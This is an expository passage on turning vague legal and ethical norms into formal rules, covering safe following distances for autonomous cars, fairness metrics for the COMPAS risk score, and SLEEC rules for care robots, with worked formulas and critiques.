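That figure depends heavily on an assumption about reaction time. Since an autonomous vehicle can react almost instantly, Rizaldi and colleagues set its reaction time to zero. Two cars with equal brakes and equal speeds then travel equally far as they stop, so the checker accepts a gap of one centimetre between them. The human drivers in California could not have stopped in time at that distance. The data did not include how hard each vehicle could brake, so the team estimated this from typical tyre friction. Another version of the checker allowed for measurement errors in the inputs. With the largest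 errors the team tried, it could prove only 90.92% of the data points safe. A negative answer from this version means only that it found no proof of safety.

### Temporal logic

The checker judges one moment at a time, but a traffic rule applies to a whole journey and often depends on what happened a few seconds earlier. Temporal logic can express this. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, and it adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), used a version called metric temporal logic, which can also state time limits. Its main operators are:

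- G(φ): φ holds now and at every later moment.
- F(φ): φ holds now or at some later moment.
- P(φ): φ held at the previous moment.
- O(φ): φ held at some moment in the past. A time limit can follow the letter, so O[0, 3](φ) means that φ held at some moment in the last three seconds.

Maierhofer and colleagues worked in four steps. They collected the relevant statutes and court decisions and consulted lawyers, restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, defined the predicates, and combined these into a formula. The restatement in ordinary language lets lawyers check the interpretation without reading any logic. With shorter names for the predicates, the rule on safe distance is:

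G( SameLane ∧ InFront ∧ ¬O[0, 3](CutIn ∧ P(¬CutIn)) → SafeDistance )

The part "CutIn ∧ P(¬CutIn)" is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, because the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not just before. The whole formula means that whenever another vehicle is in front in the same lane and has not begun to cut in during the last three seconds, the car must keep a safe distance from it.

The exception for cut-ins is sensible, since otherwise any driver who squeezed in ahead would put the car behind in breach. But the three seconds are a parameter the team chose. The German rule includes the word "generally", which makes it defeasible, with no fixed list of exceptions. The formula replaces that word with a single exception. A driver who closes up to let an ambulance through breaks the formula, though a court might well excuse the driver.

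SafeDistance is true if the gap is larger than

v_r × t + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b_r and b_f are their strongest braking, and t is the rear car's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set t to 0.3 seconds, b_r to 10 m/s² and b_f to 10.5 m/s². If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is 9 + 45 − 42.9, or about 11 metres. If the rear car is doing 35 m/s and the front car 25 m/s, it is 42 metres.

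They checked the rules against recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly on German motorways. Only 62.92% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout. This is consistent with the 99.74% from California, because that figure counted separate moments rather than vehicles and allowed no reaction time.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is vague because courts have to decide cases on poor evidence. They think the rules for autonomous vehicles can be exact because these vehicles record their surroundings. Better records would show how large a gap was, but not how large it should have been or whether 0.3 seconds is the legally correct reaction time.

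A monitor, a program that checks a trace against such a formula, can detect that a car broke the rule but cannot prove that the car never will. Such a proof requires the rule to also specify what a car must do when the gap becomes too small.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all of whom worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aimed to prove that a car never *causes* an accident. They did not try to prove that it will never be in one, because other drivers can crash into it whatever it does.

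Whether a driver has caused an accident depends on a norm. In tort law, the duty of care obliges people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. For driving, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues interpret this as a duty to be ready for the worst that other road users might reasonably do. They formalise five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

The formula for this rule has four parameters besides the speeds. The rear car needs ρ seconds to respond, and during that time it might still be accelerating, at up to a. After that it brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less. The smallest safe distance is then

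d = v_r × ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

1. While it responds, the rear car speeds up from 30 to 32 m/s and covers 30 + 1 = 31 metres.
2. It then brakes from 32 m/s to a standstill, which takes 32²/8 = 128 metres.
3. The front car stops within 30²/16 = 56.25 metres.

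The safe distance is therefore 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, step 2 takes 85.3 metres and the safe distance falls to about 60 metres.

Comparing final positions is enough here because RSS assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The problem in the earlier example arose because the rear car had the stronger brakes.

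The rest of the proof is about what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. Once the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Before any collision, there must be a moment when the gap first falls below d, and the gap is then still large enough for the proper response to prevent the collision. The same argument applies each later time this happens, so the rear car never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked version of this result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

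The proof holds for any b below B, including both 4 m/s² and 6 m/s², so it gives no basis for choosing between a gap of 103 metres and one of 60. The choice of b depends partly on the car, since one with worn tyres on a wet road may be unable to brake at 6 m/s², and then the guarantee no longer holds. It also depends on a decision about how hard a car should have to brake, and how much of the road it may take up to avoid braking hard.

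B requires a similar decision because the rear car cannot measure how hard the car ahead can brake. A higher B covers more real cars but makes the required gap longer. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. In the example with b = 4 m/s², the gap would then be 159 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally. They conclude that regulators should set the parameters, perhaps with different values for human drivers, robotic cars and icy roads.

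The definitions in this section give very different answers for two cars at 30 m/s:

| Definition | Response time | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | 0 s | 7.84 m/s² | 7.84 m/s² | Anything above 0 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 11 m |
| RSS, stronger braking | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| RSS, weaker braking | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |

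The need for a proof also influenced what RSS requires of drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an interpretation of the law that people would accept, that would not block traffic, and that a computer could verify efficiently. They considered a variant in which a driver must also speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, but this could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front. Under the definition they chose, a car can work out its duty towards every other vehicle separately and obey the strictest one. Under the variant, it would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof.

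The proof assumes that the gap and the speeds are known. A real car has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors, which includes the difficult task of recognising objects in images. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, using redundant sensors and a statistical argument instead of a proof.

### Translation by language models

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand, which takes expertise and time. Researchers have since tried using language models to write such formulas. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a 2024 system that translated traffic rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. It was 72.91% accurate when it used GPT-4 prompted with worked examples and instructions to reason step by step.

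More recent models do better, at least on requirements in general. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, had seven models translate 500 requirements from several fields into signal temporal logic, a relative of metric temporal logic for measured quantities. The strongest models got about 89% right at the first attempt. One weaker model translated "The projector blackout blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes" with F instead of G, so the formula required the blind to be closed only at some moment in those five minutes.

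To correct such errors, Ye and Yin translated each formula back into English for a user to check, as LeanSide does with students' proofs. With this feedback, the strong models scored between 98.0% and 99.2%. Ye and Yin argue that better models alone would not have achieved this, because people often leave out a threshold or time limit they have in mind, and a translator cannot recover it from the text.

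This remedy works only if the user knows what the sentence was supposed to mean. Someone who writes a requirement for a blind can supply the missing number. There is nobody to ask about the safe distance in the Vienna Convention, because the countries that agreed on the convention never had a number in mind.

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, translate 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into Prolog, a logic programming language without temporal operators. The best prompt, which made the model describe the traffic scene before writing any logic, produced 15 correct translations, compared with 12 for a prompt that gave examples instead. With 20 rules, this is weak evidence that the prompt helped. When a rule contained an open-textured phrase such as "reasonable distance", the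 model often wrote a predicate like safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) without defining what was safe. Zin and colleagues rightly regard this as faithful to the text, but a car cannot act on an undefined predicate.

Selecting the right rule is also difficult. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that language models often retrieve provisions irrelevant to a traffic situation or miss ones that apply. Linking the law to a classification of traffic scenes improved the matching of laws to 5,897 scenarios by 29.1%. It also improved the accuracy of requirements derived from Chinese law, by 36.9% for obligations and 38.2% for prohibitions.

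*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Britain, into checks that a computer can run, with people supplying the missing numbers. For Rule 126, on following distance, the check multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road conditions and the type of vehicle. The choice to use only the largest factor affects the required distance. If fog calls for one and a half times the distance and a wet road for twice, a car in fog on a wet road needs twice the distance under this check, whereas multiplying the factors would require three times.

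Dagda and colleagues then rewarded a driving model for passing the checks, and the share of checks it passed in simulation rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The same checks produced both the reward and the score, and another AI model identified the road conditions from the camera image. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to satisfy a given formula, but it does not show whether a driving examiner would have approved of the distances.

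### The careful and competent driver

British law has so far stated the standard itself in words rather than as a formula. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this is already the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely.

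The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft of the statement, on which the government consulted the public from June to September 2026. One of the draft's ten principles is that vehicles should adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins", but it gives no distance or reaction time. The draft provides a number only indirectly, through another principle that vehicles should follow the Highway Code. Rule 126 of the Code advises drivers to leave a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s.

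Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport decided against one for now and chose to assess behaviour instead. Too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to produce statistically meaningful results, the risk varies between types of road, and collision figures become available only after the government has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had started from the same shortage of data and turned to a formula. They calculated that it would take some 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours, and that the count would have to restart after every software change.

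The Department for Transport reports that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, but that people could readily describe how such a driver behaves. Two government agencies have therefore adapted the framework that driving examiners use so that assessors can apply it to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for examiners. Both countries rely largely on the judgement of a trained person. Unlike the cut-in formula, an examiner can allow for a situation that nobody foresaw. However, two examiners may disagree, and a manufacturer cannot prove in advance that its car will pass.

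The two approaches can be combined. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, which would take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it, uses the same standard of a competent and careful driver and requires manufacturers to submit a safety case structured as claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer could include an RSS proof in its case, and the regulator would then have to decide whether a competent and careful driver would count on braking at 6 m/s² or only at 4 m/s².

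## Competing formulas for a fair risk score

Formulas for fairness can conflict, so that meeting one makes it impossible to meet another. The definitions of a safe distance avoid this problem because they differ mainly in strictness, and a car that keeps the longest gap satisfies all of them. The standard example of conflicting fairness formulas is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

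### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on their answers to a questionnaire. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

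| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups, so equal scores meant equal risk (Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026). ProPublica answered that such a score may serve judges well but looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

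### Two predicates and an identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, states both ideas as exact conditions. They use three quantities, which a program can calculate for each group by counting:

- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score labelled high risk.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of reoffenders whom the score labelled low risk.
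- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of people labelled high risk who reoffended.

For two groups b and w, the predicates are:

Error rate balance: FPR_b = FPR_w and FNR_b = FNR_w

Predictive parity: PPV_b = PPV_w

Both formulas are computable, but COMPAS fails both if "=" means exact equality. Northpointe's defence treats 63% and 59% as equal, so it needs a tolerance, which someone has to choose, just as someone has to choose the braking rates in the formula for a safe distance.

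The two predicates are linked through the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of N people:

1. The score correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) × N reoffenders as high risk.
2. It wrongly labels (1 − p) × FPR × N other people as high risk.
3. By the definition of PPV, the wrong labels divided by the correct ones equal (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Putting the first two expressions into the third and solving for FPR gives

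FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,200 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 600 people reoffend, and the score correctly labels 390 of them high risk. Those 390 are 60% of everyone labelled high risk, so the total is 650 and 260 of the labels are wrong. That is 43% of the 600 people who do not reoffend. In the second group, 360 people reoffend, and the score correctly labels 234 of them but wrongly labels 156 of the other 840, or 19%. No algorithm can remove this difference while PPV, FNR and the base rates stay the same, and the same arithmetic applies to a human judge.

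Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They required each score to match the actual rate of reoffending in both groups, and the average score to be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and among people who do not. A method can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score is enough, though useless to a judge. Chouldechova's identity has a further exception because it concerns only the high-risk label. A tool that never wrongly labels anyone high risk has an FPR of zero in both groups, even if it misses half the reoffenders in each.

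The base rates come from arrests, not offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, all of these comparisons may be misleading. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a processing error in ProPublica's data that raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error substantially affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

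### What the word "fair" leaves open

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which predicate expressed fairness, though they could have computed both from the same records and agreed on every number. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

There are good reasons for each formula. Suppose a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve about three months longer on average than their counterparts in the second group, though they have done nothing to deserve the extra time. On the other side, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means a different risk in each group, a judge has an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently because of their group.

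Either choice also has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while giving both groups the same PPV, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Using a different cutoff for each race can also balance the error rates, but then two people with the same score can get different labels.

Adding more criteria does not settle the matter. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of criteria the groups satisfy, there is another criterion they violate. Their theorem counts every statistical difference between the groups as a violation of some criterion, including differences nobody would think unfair, so it doesn't show that a short list of the criteria that matter would be inadequate. But people would still have to decide which ones matter.

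### Whether the law selects a formula

One reply is that fairness is too general a norm, and that a particular legal duty may fit one formula better than the others. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates, often called statistical parity, suit hiring and university admissions, where the law may require them, but are hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. New York City's rules for hiring software require a comparison of selection rates, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), while the EU's AI Act requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify a measure.

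American employment law seems to come closest to a formula. Its four-fifths rule treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's as a sign of possible discrimination. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) explains that the rule is only an initial screening tool, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the legal test of disparate impact as statistical parity "by another name". In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that employers must show that their tests relate to job performance, which a ratio of selection rates cannot establish. In 2009 the court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a test for firefighters because they differed between groups.

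Under European law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground such as race. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The second definition is defeasible, because the disadvantage is not discrimination if the rule pursues a legitimate aim proportionately. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) concludes that a metric alone cannot assess these exceptions, so a court may find discrimination in a system that scores as fair, or find a system lawful although it disadvantages a group. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) likewise finds that statistical parity neither establishes nor rules out discrimination. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) warns of "fairness hacking", in which developers pick whichever metric makes their system look fair.

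A metric can still help a lawyer decide where to look, and a better one might follow the law more closely. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, propose a measure for the UK called "conditional estimation parity". UK law accepts some true differences between people as legitimate, so the measure accounts for errors in a model's estimates instead of treating every gap between groups as suspect. Calculating those errors exactly would require knowing the true process that produces the outcomes, which nobody observes. Accuracy is also not always a defence. Insurers in the EU could once charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics, but the European Court of Justice ended this in 2012.

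### How much a tolerance helps

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but few people would call a score unfair because of a difference of one percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let FPR, FNR and PPV each differ between groups by up to five points. They found many combinations that satisfy the identity when base rates are less than 20 points apart. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but the later result shows that base rates can still differ fairly widely.

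This reply works for COMPAS, at least on paper. With its base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool could have these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 65% | 60% |
| FNR | 50% | 45% |
| FPR | 29% | 24% |

The values for white defendants are close to what COMPAS achieves. But to reach an FNR of 50% for Black defendants, COMPAS would have to label far fewer of them high risk, which would probably require a different cutoff for each race. Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for groups of people whose selection would satisfy all three constraints. They often found one, but the search used the known outcomes, so it does not show that a model could pick those people in advance.

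A tolerance can also hide the difference that people complained about. ProPublica's complaint was that one group's false positive rate was nearly twice the other's. Suppose a tool labels so few people high risk that it misses 90% of reoffenders in both groups, with a PPV of 0.6 in both and base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The false positive rates are then 7% and 3%, which are within five points of each other even though the first is more than twice the second.

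### Similar people and causal models

Other definitions avoid the clash because they do not compare averages between groups. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar treatment for similar people:

D(C(x₁), C(x₂)) ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂).

Here d measures how different two people are, D measures how differently the system C treats them, and L is a constant. This condition resembles the local robustness that verifiers prove for image networks, so the same tools could in principle prove it for a small network. But someone must first define d, for example by deciding whether a 19-year-old and a 40-year-old with two arrests each are similar.

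Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, tests whether the decision would have been the same if the person's race had been different. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this the question at issue in anti-discrimination law, but points out that the answer depends on a causal model. If caste affects how much education people get, a lender that adjusts for education may conceal discrimination. For COMPAS, a similar question is whether a defendant's race affected how often the police had arrested them before.

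*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a classifier can achieve both error rate balance and predictive parity if people change their behaviour in response to it. Chouldechova's identity implies that a classifier with any false positives can do this only if the changed behaviour makes the groups' base rates equal.

### Checking COMPAS with a solver

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, used the SMT solver Z3 to check COMPAS records against five ethical requirements. Their logic combines temporal operators with operators for obligation and permission. They report that COMPAS satisfied two requirements and failed three, and conclude that it is not ethical. The three it failed are:

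- It must assess people without using sensitive attributes.
- It must not label people as reoffenders on the basis of sensitive attributes.
- It must not label people as reoffenders if they have no prior offences.

The verdict depends partly on the definition of fairness. Priya T.V. and Rao call a system fair if it does not use sensitive attributes, so their test includes neither error rate balance nor predictive parity. They leave conflicting notions of fairness to future work.

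It depends even more on how they linked the predicates to the data:

| Predicate | Condition in the data |
|---|---|
| The system considers the person's sensitive attributes | The person's race is African-American |
| The system assesses the person's risk | The person reoffended |
| The system labels the person as a reoffender | The score is 5 or more |
| The system permits an appeal | The risk label is "High" |

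The formula for the first failed requirement is "if the system does not consider sensitive attributes, it assesses the person". With these definitions, the formula means that everyone who is not African-American reoffended, so a single white defendant who did not reoffend violates it. The score does not appear in the formula, so no change to COMPAS could alter the result.

The second failed requirement forbids "if the system considers sensitive attributes, it labels the person as a reoffender". An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so records could comply only if every defendant were African-American and had a score below 5. The third requirement has the same fault, since it requires every defendant to have no prior offences and a low score. Replacing "if" with "and" would correct the third requirement, but in the second it would forbid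 a high score for any African-American defendant, whatever the reason.

The appeals requirement passed, but the data used to check it contain only each person's level of risk, so the result is no evidence that anyone could appeal.

Priya T.V. and Rao say they checked recorded decisions, not the model's internal workings, and that their results illustrate a method without making claims about the deployed system. Records of scores cannot show whether a program used race, because a program that uses features correlated with race could produce the same scores. With access to the model, a verifier might prove that changing the race input never changes the score. That proof would not settle the legal question, because direct discrimination in the UK can also rest on an exact proxy, as Sargeant and Magnusson explain. British courts have treated a statutory retirement age that differed for men and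 women as a proxy for sex.

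## Turning ethical principles into rules for care robots

A carer helping someone dress will usually close the curtains first without thinking about it, but a robot will do so only if someone has written a rule for it. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for writing such rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers agree on the rules while the robot is still under development, whereas Priya T.V. and Rao matched their predicates to COMPAS records that already existed.

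### From autonomy to a rule about curtains

Townsend and colleagues' example is a robot that helps a person dress at home. It has cameras, understands speech, controls the curtains and can contact a support team. The user wears a smart watch that monitors their health. The method has five stages, and respect for autonomy passes through them like this:

1. **Choose principles.** The group starts from a list of basic duties by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others. It adds principles from law, professional codes and AI guidelines, including autonomy and privacy.
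2. **Relate them to what the robot can do.** No sensor detects autonomy, so the group picks a proxy, here the user's instructions. This gives a first rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them.
3. **Look for concerns.** People outside might see the user undressed, which threatens privacy.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** The group decides that privacy matters more here and adds an exception: unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.
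5. **Reassess the new rule.** A refusal could upset the user badly, so the group adds another exception: if an undressed user is highly distressed, the robot obeys the request after all.

The group repeats the last three stages until another round seems unlikely to improve the rule. Townsend and colleagues mention one more possible exception, for when the lights are off at night and nobody could see in.

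Oddly, the finished rule makes the robot refuse an undressed adult who calmly asks for open curtains in their own home, but comply if that adult becomes distressed enough. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* objects that letting pre-selected people choose a robot's norms is paternalistic, because people have a right to make their own choices if they harm nobody else. Townsend and colleagues do include users in the group that chooses the norms, but the person who lives with the robot may not have been one of them.

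### What "unless" means

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the curtain rule into classical logic. They use three variables for what the robot senses and three for what it must do:

- a: the user asks the robot to open the curtains
- d: the user is dressed
- h: the user is highly distressed
- o: the robot must open the curtains
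- n: the robot must not open them
- s: the robot must explain why

They first had to settle what "unless" means. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she will miss the meeting if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add "though if she is in Rome she may still attend remotely" without contradiction. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the logician W. V. Quine, for whom "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A". The words "in which case" then state what happens if B is true. The curtain rule becomes three formulas:

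a ∧ d → o

a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s

a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

Whenever the user asks, exactly one of these applies. Each exception is now part of the conditions, so the defeasible rule has become ordinary "if" statements.

Classical logic treats o (the robot opens the curtains) and n (the robot keeps them closed) as unrelated, so a set of rules could require both without any contradiction. To expose the conflict, an engineer has to add the premise that o and n cannot both hold.

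The other gap appears when information is missing. If the robot has information that the user is not highly distressed but none about whether they are dressed, the formulas imply neither o nor n. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in Prolog, which treats any fact it cannot derive as false. With no information about clothing or distress, the Prolog version therefore treats the user as undressed and calm, and keeps the curtains closed. That is probably the safer default, but it comes from how Prolog works rather than from a decision by the people who wrote the rule.

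Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, even if every condition and obligation is a single variable or its negation. Although a computer can quickly check a counterexample (a situation that satisfies all the rules but not the obligation), no known method always determines quickly whether one exists. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every condition is a negated variable and every obligation an unnegated one. These results matter most to designers who want to examine many rules at once, whereas a robot that already has the values of a, d and h only has to find the line of the curtain rule that applies.

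Other researchers read a series of exceptions differently. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) give a rule that a firefighting drone sounds an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C. They intend the heat to cancel every response, because it suggests a fire. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise gives priority to the last exception. Under Troquard and colleagues' definition, an exception counts only if the ones before it hold. At 40 °C with nobody nearby, the drone would have to sound the alarm under this definition, but could stay silent under Getir Yaman and colleagues' reading. Both readings give the same result in the curtain example,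 where a user who is both dressed and distressed gets open curtains.

### What automated checks find

People with different expertise may write rules that do not fit together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool that looks for such problems. Its rules can include deadlines, as in "when the user asks, open the curtains within 30 minutes, unless the user is underdressed". Across nine case studies with 233 rules, teams using the tool identified 62 problems. The tool looks for several kinds:

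- **Redundant rules.** Suppose the robot must signal as soon as a dressed user asks, and must open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule then adds nothing.
- **Rules that can never apply.** If another rule forbids opening the curtains for 40 minutes after any request, a request from a dressed user always leads to a violation. No trace that obeys both rules contains such a request, so a proof that the robot obeys them would be vacuous for those requests.
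- **Conflicts in particular situations.** Two rules may be compatible most of the time but clash after certain events.
- **Rules that are too strict.** They rule out something the robot is supposed to do.
- **Rules that are too weak.** They allow something that people wanted to prevent.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, extend the method to cover building and verifying the robot. They illustrate it with ALMI, a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

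- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

The rules use the user's assent as a proxy for autonomy. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids any call before minute four. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. That removes the conflict, but it also weakens the protection of autonomy when there is no fire, because the user's refusal then blocks a call for only one minute. An exception for smoke alarms would have been more precise, but the checker does not distinguish between the two repairs.

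The fall rule is also too strict because it would stop the robot from calling for help in time when a user is unconscious and cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban on calling without assent to responsive users. The robot then needs a way to tell whether a user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

Sometimes it is much less clear how to repair a conflict between rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient who changes their consent while a system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. The new consent no longer allows the monitoring, but stopping it would defeat the system's medical purpose. Feng and colleagues' tool identified the two conflicting rules, and people had to decide between them.

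After the rules pass these checks, a verifier can test a model of the robot against them. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a version of ALMI designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The verifier returned a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call for help comes after five minutes instead of four. The example illustrates the process but includes no results from trials in people's homes.

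### What the checks miss

A checker can find that rules are too strict or too weak only if someone has written down what the robot must be able to do or must never do. The checker found the problem with the unconscious user by comparing the fall rule with the robot's stated safety purpose, and it would have passed the rule if that purpose had not been stated.

The 30-minute curtain rule has two such gaps. If the user is underdressed, the rule lifts the robot's duty to open the curtains but does not forbid opening them. It also checks the user's clothing only at the moment of the request. If the user asks while dressed and then starts to undress, the robot can open the curtains 20 minutes later and still comply. The tool would find both gaps if someone specified that the curtains must never open while the user is undressed, but a person who thought of that requirement would probably have written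 a better rule.

No check compares the rules with the principle. The rules can be consistent even if the group was wrong to treat instructions as a proxy for autonomy, for example because the user is confused and regrets the instruction minutes later.

### Measuring dress and distress

The curtain rule also depends on how the robot decides whether someone is undressed or highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In its example, the user scores how much each kind of clothing counts towards being dressed: 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.8 for a nightgown or robe, 1 for a dress and 0.1 for socks or a hat. The user counts as dressed if the total is at least 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, which is enough, but trousers and a hat reach only 0.6.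 A robe alone scores 0.8, so a user wearing only a robe counts as dressed even if it is hanging open.

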